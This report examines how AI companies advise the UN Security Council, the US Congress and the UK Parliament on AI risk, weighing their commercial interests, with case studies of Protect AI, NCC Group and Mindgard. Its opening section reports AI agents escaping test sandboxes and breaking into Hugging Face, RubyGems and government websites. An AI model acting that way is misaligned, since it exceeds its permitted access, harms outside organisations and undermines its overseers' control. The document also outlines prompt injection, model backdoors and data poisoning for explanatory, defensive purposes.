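# How companies advise legislatures, NATO and governments on AI risk

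## Which companies advise governments on AI risk, and by what routes

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), or buy it for their ministries and armed forces, get much of their advice on its dangers from AI companies. Executives testify before legislatures, and engineers carry out studies for ministries, sit on advisory boards and demonstrate attacks to officials in private. These companies usually understand the technology better than the officials do, but they stand to gain or lose from what the officials decide. How far a government can rely on their advice depends on who gives it and whether outsiders can check it.

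On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download AI models. France convened the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the Council's first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

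Altman told the UN Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Both wanted governments to act. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reported that an OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before that Altman planned to ask for benchmarks that measure what models can do and how good the companies' safeguards are.

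In Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Delangue instead argued that the world needs open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) "more than ever". OpenAI's AI systems had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and he said that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His argument may well be right, but Hugging Face hosts open-source models and so has an interest in the Council accepting it.

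The governments disagreed about regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France and China also spoke for stronger regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any global regulatory scheme. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted each country to build its own expertise first.

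It is hard to say what the advice changed, because a government that adopts a company's proposal may have reached the same idea separately. The United States and China were already discussing a system to notify each other of serious AI incidents before Amodei asked the Council for international incident reporting.

Companies have not always taken part in the UN Security Council's meetings on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the first such meeting, in July 2023, that the few big companies leading the race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). In his own text of the speech, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), Clark named the political power that comes with AI development as one of the two central issues of AI in this century. Security Council Report's *High-Level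 Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the UN Secretary-General and two academics, but no company, as the expected briefers for the September 2025 debate.

### What the advisers sell

Altman and Amodei lead *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google and Meta are also frontier developers. These companies sell access to their models to governments as well as businesses, so a government can be both a developer's customer and its regulator.

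*AI security vendors*, such as Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Mindgard, sell tools or services that protect AI systems from attack or test them for weaknesses. HiddenLayer sells software that scans a model for signs of tampering before a customer installs it, and software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs while it runs. A vendor's market grows when officials decide that AI systems need checking.

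General security consultancies, such as Britain's NCC Group, test computer systems, advise clients on defence and help them after a breach. Many have added AI to that work, and in that part of their business they are also AI security vendors. Governments also hire them to write studies, so a consultancy may help draft a standard and later test its clients against it. Hugging Face does not fit any of these descriptions well.

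### The risks they brief on

Most organisations download AI models or rent access to them rather than train their own, so they have to trust both the model and the data behind it. This creates a supply-chain risk, because someone who tampers with either can plant hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays idle until it receives a certain input. Bluhm (2026), in *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New*, an article for HiddenLayer, warns that a modified model can load correctly, pass integrity checks and appear to work as before. A week before the article, researchers from the US Department of Homeland Security had briefed the House of Representatives using models without their built-in refusals. Those models produced detailed guidance on mass-casualty attacks within seconds.

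Bluhm recommends, in part, HiddenLayer's scanner. Each scan produces an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models, data and software in a system that lets its owner trace and check every part. But he concedes that scanning does not deal with the kind of modification that the House saw. For that he recommends controls on where a model comes from and detection while it runs, and HiddenLayer sells the detection. The concession makes the article more credible than most sales material, and it also shows how a company can use a briefing about one danger to sell protection against several.

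A second risk is that language models receive both their instructions and their working material as text, and do not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, email or document that a model will read, a technique called *prompt injection*. The damage is greater when the model can also send messages or run programs. Bluhm argues that a second language model is a poor safeguard, since an attack that fools the first may also fool the second, and that a separate, simpler classifier is safer. The argument is reasonable, and it favours HiddenLayer's design over those of some rivals.

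Models are also worth stealing. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called its *weights*, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. The thief can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer cut off the thief's access.

Anthropic's briefings on its model Mythos were about the ability of some models to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Defenders want the same ability so they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Any advice on who should have such a model is therefore also advice on who may sell it, and to whom.

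The Security Council met mainly because AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, sometimes act outside their permitted scope. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) of an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, whose investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Stanciuc also records a May incident involving OpenAI's agents at the software library RubyGems, and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during tests. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files.

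Advisers often conflate *AI security*, which means keeping a system sound when someone attacks it, with *AI safety*, which means keeping it from causing harm, including by its own behaviour. Bluhm draws the distinction a little more narrowly, with safety as guiding a model to behave well in expected conditions and security as holding it to that behaviour in hostile ones. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of safety at OpenAI and a breach of security at Hugging Face. A committee that listens only to security vendors will learn a lot about attackers but little about models that misbehave without being attacked.

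### The routes, from open to secret

The table lists the routes only roughly from most to least open, because practice varies between countries and the public can learn more from a published study than from an uninformative hearing.

| Route | What happens | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony (in Britain, oral evidence) | A legislative committee questions a company's representative. | Anyone can, since committees normally hold such sessions in public and publish a transcript. |
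| Written evidence | A company sends a committee a document. | Anyone can once the committee publishes it, though the committee may hold back sensitive parts. |
| Public comment | A company answers a US federal agency that has asked for views on a proposed rule or question. | Anyone can, usually online. |
| Commissioned study | A government pays a company for research on which to base policy. | Anyone can if the government publishes it; otherwise only officials can. |
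| Advisory committee | An executive body appoints a standing group of outsiders. | The public can usually see the members' names and the final advice, and less often the discussion. |
| Conference or exercise | Officials and companies meet at an event or rehearse an attack together. | Participants can, and everyone else depends on what the organiser releases. |
| Closed briefing | A company meets legislators, officials or their staff in private. | Only the people in the room know what was said, unless one of them talks. |
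| Classified briefing | A closed briefing includes secret information. | Only people with the right security clearance can, and they may not repeat it. |

The Security Council session ranks near the top among these routes. The UN put an automatic transcript of the 2025 debate online, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and also keeps official records. The UN's 2023 advisory body ranks a step lower. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed its 39 members, including technology executives, for a year.

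Public comment has the firmest legal footing of the American routes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Most were on public websites, but the researchers had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 of them.

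One executive can use several routes within days. The evening after he addressed the Council, Altman attended a White House dinner with Donald Trump, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and several technology executives, and such dinners are not transcribed.

### Why officials need the companies

Governments turn to frontier developers for advice partly because the developers control access to the models. In the United States and Britain, government testers largely examine models with the developers' agreement. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as a place where companies could voluntarily submit advanced models, and the access of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on company consent. Companies hold most of the incident data too. Hugging Face wrote the forensic timeline of its own break-in, and Anthropic disclosed its own four cases.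 Outsiders sometimes uncover incidents, as when Transluce, an independent evaluation lab, revealed that OpenAI's agents had intruded into American and Australian government websites.

Expertise is also scarce, and many of the people who have it, including some of the companies' critics, have worked at the companies. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two former OpenAI employees who now question the company's motives, as well as a former head of CAISI who now works at Transluce. Andrew Strait, until recently at AISI, noted in the same article that AI, unlike aviation or restaurants, has no universal standards for testing safety and security. Without such standards, officials have little to check a company's account against.

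This dependence creates a conflict of interest, because the people best placed to describe a danger also own the product that causes or treats it. Conrad Stosz, the former head of CAISI, observed that the frontier developers were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight by the government agency equipped to provide it. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thinks that safety talk helps the leading companies build a "moat" against smaller rivals before they go public. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) also noted that regulation could favour the leading labs.

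David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has said that Anthropic wants regulation in order to sideline competitors, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, instead fears that the companies' talk weakens the political will to regulate them at all. Which of them is nearer the truth depends on the particular measure a company asks for, not on its general warnings about humanity. A demand for licences that only rich firms can afford fits Sacks's charge, while a promise of audits that the companies design themselves fits Kokotajlo's concern.

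A coming share sale may explain how loud the companies' warnings have become, but it cannot explain why they began. Both companies announced preliminary filings for a listing in June 2026, and the critic Gary Marcus called their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". But OpenAI had already called for an international AI authority in 2023. That same year, Clark spoke to the Council and Altman testified to Congress, where he expected lawmakers to produce a basic framework.

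A company's motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false, and independent confirmation is a better test than sincerity. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Council alongside the three company heads. He acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but answered that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. He also criticised the companies, saying that they concede catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution, and that they could slow down if they chose to.

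### Capture, advocates and brokers

*Regulatory capture* happens when policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can occur without bribes or bad faith. Tran and colleagues consider AI especially exposed because regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. They take the narrower idea of *information capture* from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. In this form, an industry gains influence by controlling the volume or technical content of the information officials rely on. For example, a firm could flood an agency with detail that only the firm's engineers can assess.

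Either charge is hard to prove. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Proving capture requires evidence that the industry changed the policy and that the public was worse off as a result. Closed briefings make both harder to show, because outsiders cannot compare what a company asked for with what it got.

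The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an *issue advocate*, who argues for one policy with supporting evidence, from an *honest broker*, who lays out the range of options and leaves the choice to those accountable for it. At the Council, Amodei was an issue advocate with his list of requests, and so was Bengio, who has no frontier model to sell and called for the licensing of frontier AI. Advocacy is a normal, legitimate part of politics, but it becomes a problem when officials mistake an advocate for a broker, which is easy to do when the advocate is the only person in the room who understands the system. The Council heard from several advocates with different interests, so it still got something like a range of options, unlike an official in a closed meeting with one company.

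Five questions can be put to any company that advises a government on AI risk:

1. Who spoke, and for whom?
2. What did they ask the government to do?
3. What did they sell, to that government or to anyone its decision would affect?
4. What did they disclose about that interest, and what part of the advice can the public read?
5. What did the government do with the advice?

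## Protect AI before the US House of Representatives, December 2023

Protect AI was a Seattle start-up that sold security software for *machine learning*, the method behind most modern AI, in which a program learns patterns from data. On 12 December 2023 its co-founder and chief executive, Ian Swanson, testified before the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity. The company is a useful case for the five questions because most of what it told Congress is in print, as is its advertising from the same months.

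President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI six weeks earlier. It gave tasks to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The subcommittee wanted advice on how the two should carry out those tasks.

All four witnesses worked for companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Besides Swanson, they were Debbie Taylor Moore, who led security consulting at IBM; Timothy O'Neill, head of information security at Hitachi Vantara, a data and industrial-technology subsidiary of Hitachi; and Alex Stamos, the Democrats' witness, who also taught at Stanford. Stamos had joined SentinelOne, which sells AI software for detecting intrusions,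 about a month earlier. All four testified under oath, and House rules required them to disclose some of their interests.

### The inventory nobody could produce

*Testimony of Ian Swanson* (2023) began with the claim that a machine-learning model is company property, like a database or a laptop, and needs protecting in the same way. Banks had used such models against fraud for over a decade, and other models monitored energy infrastructure. From his own experience, Swanson estimated that millions were running in the United States.

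He next argued that hardly anyone could list their AI models. He asked the members whether they would eat a cake without knowing its baker, ingredients or recipe. Then he asked whether any witness, business or agency could give the committee a full inventory of its models, including how they were made and by whom. His written statement left the question open, but at the hearing he answered, "Likely not."

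Swanson said the danger came from missing inventories and shared parts together. Developers build models from open-source software that thousands of organisations use, so one compromised part could reach them all. He compared this to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network-management product, and customers including federal agencies installed it. He concluded that both makers and users of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk."

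Swanson's reasoning is coherent, but the middle step relies on his own assertion, as he offered no survey of what companies or agencies could list. No other witness contradicted him, and Moore agreed that CISA needed to know which applications contained AI. Her written statement, though, referred to an "existing" inventory of AI uses that the government could improve. The government therefore had a starting point, although a list of uses is much less than Swanson had in mind, since it need not name the models, let alone their ingredients.

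One of his statistics also changed during the hearing. His written statement cited a study by Synopsys, a software company, for the claim that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big-data systems use open-source software. At the hearing he said that 80% of the components in AI are open source, which is a stronger claim, because a system may contain one open-source part among hundreds. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, then understood him to have said that 80% of open-source software was at risk. He corrected her by repeating the claim about components. No witness or member mentioned the discrepancy with his written statement.

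### Three recommendations and what Protect AI sold

Swanson's first recommendation was that CISA and others work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, to write a standard for a *machine-learning bill of materials*, an earlier name for the AI bill of materials. Software companies already produced bills of materials for ordinary programs, but he argued that these do not cover the data, algorithms and training that distinguish a model from other code.

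Protect AI already sold a platform, AI Radar, that automatically generated a machine-learning bill of materials and kept it up to date, according to the company's July 2023 announcement. The company also said in the announcement that AI Radar let customers "See, Know, and Manage" their machine learning. Five months later, Swanson used the same three verbs in the requirement he asked Congress to adopt.

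Swanson's second recommendation was to invest in the security of open-source AI software. He wanted CISA and DHS to make other agencies follow standard security practices when they use it or contribute to it. Senate Bill 3050 proposed a *bug bounty* (a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws) for the foundation models that the Defense Department was adopting, and Swanson asked the committee to help extend it to every kind of AI asset. In August 2023 Protect AI had bought huntr, a bug-bounty company, and relaunched it as a platform solely for AI and machine learning.

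When Lee asked how bounties helped, Protect AI's witness described a flaw the company had learned of through this research. The flaw was in a *model registry*, the store from which an organisation loads its models. An intruder could have used it to alter a model's code, steal the model or move on to other sensitive systems. NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, rated the flaw critical. This example is the best evidence in his testimony because outsiders had assessed the flaw, and it supports bounties generally, not only huntr.

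Third, Swanson urged the government to keep listening to start-ups, so that large companies would not dominate the debate. He gave OpenAI as an example of what a start-up could do. Protect AI was itself a start-up, and had raised $48.5 million by July 2023. Richard Seewald, whose firm led the latest funding round, said at the time that none of the largest cybersecurity vendors sold a solution to the problem, and that Protect AI could take "a lion's share of this new market category."

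So every recommendation suited the company, though Swanson asked for a public standard that competitors could also meet, not an official endorsement of AI Radar. The word "required" is more of a problem, because a legal duty would have created customers for Protect AI, whereas a voluntary standard would have helped its customers compare products.

He was fairly open about his commercial interest. Everyone in the room knew that he ran a security company, and he told one member that software "from my company and others" could produce the bills. His written statement did not name AI Radar or huntr, but Protect AI named them in a post on the day of the hearing, directly after describing his testimony.

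### What a bill of materials would catch

Take an invented bank that uses one model to score card payments for fraud. In VentureBeat's *Protect AI raises $35M*, Swanson said that AI Radar recorded the open-source libraries, foundation models and outside datasets that went into a model. For the bank's model, the bill might read like this:

| Part | Entry in the bill |
|---|---|
| Model | Fraud scorer, version 4; file fingerprint; date of training; name of the engineer who approved it |
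| Bank's own data | Twelve months of card payments, with fingerprint |
| Outside data | A list of merchants linked to fraud, with supplier, date of purchase and fingerprint |
| Method | Type of algorithm and training settings |
| Software | Each open-source library, with its version |
| Storage | The model registry, with its version |

A *fingerprint* here is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too.

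Suppose an intruder replaces the model in the registry with a copy that approves every payment to one account. The copy has a different fingerprint, so the bank will detect the swap if it checks the file against the bill of materials. This check doesn't work if the intruder can also edit the bill of materials, which is why Protect AI advertised time-stamped records that nobody could alter afterwards. The bill of materials also helps with ordinary flaws, because when researchers report a vulnerability in one version of the registry software, the bank can look up whether it runs that version.

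Suppose the criminal instead breaks into the company that sells the merchant list and deletes twenty names before the bank buys it. The bank trains its model on the doctored list and records its fingerprint. Every entry in the bill is correct and every check succeeds, but the model never learns to suspect those twenty merchants. Security researchers call this *data poisoning*. The bill helps only after somebody discovers the tampering, when the bank can use it to find every model it trained on the list.

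A third criminal might find by trial and error that the model rarely flags small payments, then split a large theft into many small ones without tampering with anything. The bank could lose the money even with a perfect bill of materials.

Swanson's own answers fit this division. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, worried about attacks on the power grid and pipelines, and Swanson described one in which attackers manipulate a model that monitors the pressure in pump seals and valves so that it cancels its alerts. His remedy was red teaming, which means attacking the model on purpose to see whether it fails. The inventory would only tell defenders which models to test. The company's post was less careful, promising that users of a bill of materials would "know where the risks are", although it would only show them where the parts are.

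### What the members and the other witnesses made of it

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, pressed Swanson hardest on the proposal. He asked how the federal government could support industry when attacks moved faster than people could follow. Swanson replied that the simplest things should come first and that the country needed to "use and require" a machine-learning bill of materials, which went beyond his formal recommendation to create a standard. Luttrell doubted that anyone could gather so much data, but Swanson said it was both possible and necessary. When Luttrell asked how a flower shop in Magnolia, Texas, would benefit, Swanson admitted this was a challenge and offered to work on it with the members.

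Garbarino had already taken a different position in his opening statement. He said AI was fundamentally software, and that CISA should fit it into existing programmes instead of starting new ones for AI alone. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, praised CISA for having done so in its recent AI roadmap, which drew on its existing work on software bills of materials. Swanson repeatedly argued the opposite, that AI consists of data as well as code and needs its own tools. Both sides accepted that someone should list a system's components. The hearing's main disagreement, which nobody debated directly or put to a vote, was whether AI needed a separate list.

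The other witnesses mostly leaned towards Garbarino's view. Moore wanted CISA to speed up its existing work rather than start over. In *Transcript*, a report on the hearing for Tech Policy Press, Miller (2023) singled out Moore's call for an inventory of AI uses, which put her closest to Swanson. IBM also had a commercial interest, since it was building toolkits for governing AI.

O'Neill warned against duplicate requirements from several agencies and said that CISA did not need its own risk framework. But he welcomed the agency's work on software bills of materials, and in written answers after the hearing he said it was important to track where data comes from and how it changes. Hitachi makes railcars and power grid equipment, so it would have to comply with whatever the agencies required.

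Stamos did not discuss bills of materials, but his view of regulation weighed against new duties for those who build models. He said Congress could not control AI by regulating a few large companies, because his Stanford students were already building generative models as coursework. He preferred to punish harms, such as an insurer's discriminatory decision, whether or not a model had produced them. For security, he wanted companies to be able to report AI incidents without fear of lawsuits or penalties, as pilots report near misses to a system that NASA runs. In hindsight, this looks like the most useful idea of the morning, because the government depends on companies for its facts and such reports would have given officials information that no vendor had selected for them.

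When Garbarino asked how Protect AI shared information with CISA, Swanson said it attended meetings with CISA, NIST and MITRE under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The company shared attack techniques and working exploits there. Secrecy is sensible for exploits, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the company discussed policy or its products at those meetings.

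After the hearing, Garbarino sent Swanson further questions, including whether NIST's framework for managing AI risk was enough to keep AI secure, and whether CISA had the staff to deal with small and open-source models. The House Committee on Homeland Security printed the replies of IBM and Hitachi, but under each question to Swanson it noted that no response had arrived by the time of publication.

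### What became of the advice

Nothing in the hearing record shows that Swanson changed policy, and nobody on the subcommittee promised to act on the bill of materials. Others already had the same idea. CISA had included software bills of materials in its AI roadmap before he spoke, and the open-source project CycloneDX had added a machine-learning version to its format in June 2023. Swanson may well have helped some members understand the idea better.

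Swanson's influence is easier to judge in defence law, because he had asked for something specific. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which Biden signed ten days after the hearing, told the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty for the foundation models it was adopting. Negotiators from the two chambers had settled the text the week before he testified, so the provision was not a result of his testimony, and they had not widened it to all AI assets as he wanted.

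Later measures dealt with the same danger, but they are even weaker evidence because many other companies, researchers and officials had been making the argument for years by then. In May 2025 CISA, the National Security Agency and allied agencies advised organisations to track the origin of the data they use in AI systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks among other subjects. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the hearing.

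Before it was sold, Protect AI announced a partnership with the contractor Leidos to secure AI for US government agencies, so the government it had advised was also a market for it. Protect AI had asked Congress not to listen only to large companies, but in April 2025 a much larger security company, Palo Alto Networks (2025), agreed to buy it. Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) announced the completed purchase on 22 July. Swanson became a vice-president in charge of product for Prisma AIRS, the buyer's line of AI security software, according to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*.

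Prisma AIRS now focuses on newer risks. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, whose software monitors and controls AI agents, to add to the product line (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). The committee has also shifted its attention to frontier developers and what their models can do. HiddenLayer and other companies still sell the bill of materials.

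## NCC Group, Mindgard and British policy on AI security, 2023 to 2026

Swanson's advice to Congress left few traces in later law. In Britain, two security firms' advice can be followed much further, because Parliament and the government published most of the documents. NCC Group, a consultancy, advised a House of Lords committee as one of many witnesses. Mindgard, a start-up that tests AI systems, wrote a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which used it to prepare a code of practice. A European standards body has since based a standard on that code.

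### What NCC Group asked the Lords for

In July 2023, the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. NCC Group (2023) announced on 8 September that it had submitted written evidence. Its chief scientist, Chris Anley, listed seven requests, ranging from better access to British data to a timetable for technical standards. The request that mattered most to the company's business was for government to promote "continuous assurance" of language models, meaning repeated checks throughout a model's life, and to make outside validation compulsory where the risk was high enough.

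Anley gave oral evidence less than two weeks later. According to NCC Group's *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023), he told the peers that generative AI had caused a verifiable "small to moderate" increase in cyber risk. He thought the risk was still worth watching because ransomware and supply-chain attacks were changing fast. He also warned that attackers could make the models leak sensitive data or return false answers.

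He advised starting with what already existed, including the government's white paper on AI, guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the work of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. If that wasn't enough, he said, Britain and its partners would have to ask whether to control AI as an offensive capability as well as regulate it as a product. Models such as Mythos have since made that a practical question.

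This was restrained evidence from a company that earns money from cyber risk. Its later publicity was a little less restrained. By February 2024, NCC Group (2024) had dropped the word "small" and was reporting that Anley had described "moderate" but "noteworthy" gains for attackers.

### Did the committee adopt NCC Group's recommendations?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report on 2 February 2024. The same day, NCC Group announced in the headline of a notice that the committee "Adopts NCC Group's Recommendations". Below the headline, the company claimed only that the report reflected the company's insights into the threat, and Anley credited "a wide range of evidence from many contributors".

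The table compares the seven requests with the committee's recommendations as NCC Group listed them. The company had an incentive to pick the recommendations that suited its claim, so the comparison probably favours it.

| What NCC Group asked for | Nearest recommendation on its list | Would it bring NCC Group work? |
|---|---|---|
| More British data for training generative AI | Look into acquiring a "sovereign" language model, which is a different idea | No |
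| Openness about where and how organisations use AI | None | Hardly |
| Continuous assurance, with compulsory third-party validation where the risk warrants it | Compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models; accredited standards and audits for the rest | Yes, directly |
| Flexible rules with regular reviews | None | No |
| More powers, money and expertise for regulators | Focused support for regulators | Indirectly, if regulators then demand more testing |
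| Skills to write AI frameworks and check AI systems | Training for officials, and secondments from industry, universities and civil society | Indirectly, since NCC Group hires people with such skills |
| A route map for technical standards | Accredited standards, but no route map | Yes, since testers need a standard to test against |

The closest match is on testing, but it is only partial. NCC Group wanted outsiders to validate risky models, whereas a compulsory safety test could be run by a government body such as AISI, which would bring NCC Group no work. The match on regulators is also partial because, according to the company's list, the committee asked for support rather than new powers.

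Several of the committee's recommendations, such as a register of AI risks and encouragement for developers to make systems safe by design, match none of the seven requests. NCC Group also quoted the committee as urging government to expand existing protections "in the areas of cyber security". The plural "areas" suggests that the company left out others named in the original sentence.

Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reported that the Lords committee thought the government's approach was too narrowly focused on safety and wanted it to rebalance towards the opportunities of AI. The committee also warned that a few technology firms could take control of the market. Security was not its main theme, and it agreed with NCC Group on some points, mostly in weaker or different terms, so "adopts" is an overstatement.

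### The other witnesses

Where the committee and NCC Group agreed, others were making the same argument. All the witnesses on 8 November 2023 discussed model testing in some way, according to the transcript in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that risk assessment before release was necessary and that third-party auditors could have a role. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, an arm of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted testing to continue after release. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that the government had to help regulators build their skills.

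Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, took part in the same discussion. His company sells software and services for auditing and governing AI systems. He supported assessing a system's impact before deployment. He also relayed an argument for closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect or modify, from a client that is a large IT corporation. The client argued that the seller could hire a third party to test the product and then accept liability if it failed. This arrangement depends on companies like Holistic AI, though Koshiyama presented it as the client's argument and said there were also arguments for open source.

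McDermid was also chairman of Rapita Systems, which sells tools for checking safety-critical software. The witness list printed in the transcript included this role, but he mentioned only his university post when he introduced himself.

Baroness Harding, who admitted she was being deliberately provocative, asked whether the arguments for closed models simply reflected their owners' commercial interests, and whether the arguments for open source were just as self-serving. Solaiman conceded that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry. Draief warned the peers that if compulsory testing became too burdensome, only the few companies able to afford it would pass. That objection also applies to NCC Group's request, since the company would be among those charging for the tests.

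The committee also heard from people with no AI product to sell. Its first session included the chair of the government's own taskforce and the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, alongside a Cambridge professor and a policy chief from the developer Stability AI, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. It wrote to ten regulators on 14 September, so it was already asking about regulators when Anley appeared days later. The report would probably have looked much the same without NCC Group.

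### What the government did with it

The Conservative government replied to the committee on 2 May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, the inquiry's list of papers). DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation opened on 15 May, shows the government's policy on compulsory checks. Officials wanted to understand the evidence more fully before regulating, and they expected binding rules to cover only the most powerful systems. They thought industry should lead any certification scheme.

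NCC Group and the committee got part of what they wanted on regulators. On 6 February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI expertise, but that was four days after the Lords report, too soon for the report to have caused it.

The Lords debated the report in November 2024, four months after Labour took office, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, replied for the new government (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Labour had promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill, so NCC Group's most valuable request has not become law for those companies.

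Anley represented the company before Parliament again on 3 February 2026, as a witness on a bill about the security of networks and information systems. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists him next to a vice-president of Amazon.

### Mindgard's study

Mindgard began in 2022 as a spin-out of Lancaster University and raised $4 million in 2023. According to Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd*, the company's main product is a platform that automatically tests a customer's AI system against hundreds of attack scenarios and identifies its weaknesses. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive, is also a professor at Lancaster.

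DSIT commissioned Mindgard to collect existing recommendations for protecting AI from attack. For *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, Garraghan (2024) searched English-language sources published between January 2020 and 12 January 2024, plus a few older papers, and selected 67 publications: 30 academic papers, 18 government documents, 14 from technology companies, four from cross-industry groups and one from news and blogs. He drew 45 distinct recommendations from them, of which 27 were technical, such as filtering poisoned records out of training data, and 18 were organisational, such as training staff.

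The UK government published the study online on 15 May 2024 with other research on the subject (UK government, *Research on the cyber security of AI*, 2024). Joseph (2024), writing in the trade press, described Mindgard as the only start-up to contribute.

Garraghan explained that he could not cover the thousands of academic papers, so he gave priority to those he judged important and effective, relying on his own expertise rather than citation counts. He also left out documents from standards bodies because many were unfinished and most were behind paywalls. Those reasons are fair, but his choices left a gap in a study whose sponsor was preparing a global standard.

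Garraghan largely rejected the idea that AI needs a whole new kind of protection. He thought many of the recommendations were ordinary cyber security, and that too much of the literature treated AI as something separate when it is still software and data running on hardware. Congressman Garbarino had made much the same argument against Swanson's separate inventory. Garraghan's position doesn't help a company that sells specialised AI testing, which makes the rest of the study easier to trust.

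He also acknowledged that the evidence was thin. He found 23 reported incidents or demonstrations of attacks on AI systems in real use, and fewer than 30% of them (at most six) were actual security incidents. Researchers had tested most of the technical defences only in laboratories. The big frameworks overlapped heavily, but they drew on a narrow set of sources and sometimes cited one another.

Other parts of the study do suit Mindgard's business. Two of the 45 recommendations, security testing and red teaming, describe its product. Garraghan called early red teaming crucial and said governments had asked for independent third parties to do such testing. He complained that existing frameworks contained little information about available tools and products, and he expected more organisations to buy AI security products. None of this is unreasonable, since the NCSC, Google and the G7 had also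 recommended testing, but Garraghan decided how to describe testing while also selling it.

### From the study to the code

DSIT officials wrote the code of practice themselves. They started from guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC had published with its American counterpart, CISA, in November 2023, and that agencies from 18 countries had endorsed. Several of the draft's twelve principles, such as "Secure your supply chain", repeat headings from those guidelines. Two commissioned studies, Mindgard's review and a separate risk assessment, also informed the draft.

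Under most of the principles in the May 2024 draft, DSIT listed supporting publications, and it credited this mapping to Mindgard in an annex. For four principles (on supply chains, documentation, testing and monitoring), the list is identical to the one Garraghan had attached to a matching recommendation. For example, the seven publications under the testing principle are the seven he had cited for red teaming. Mindgard therefore supplied the references showing wide support for the principles, which mostly came from government.

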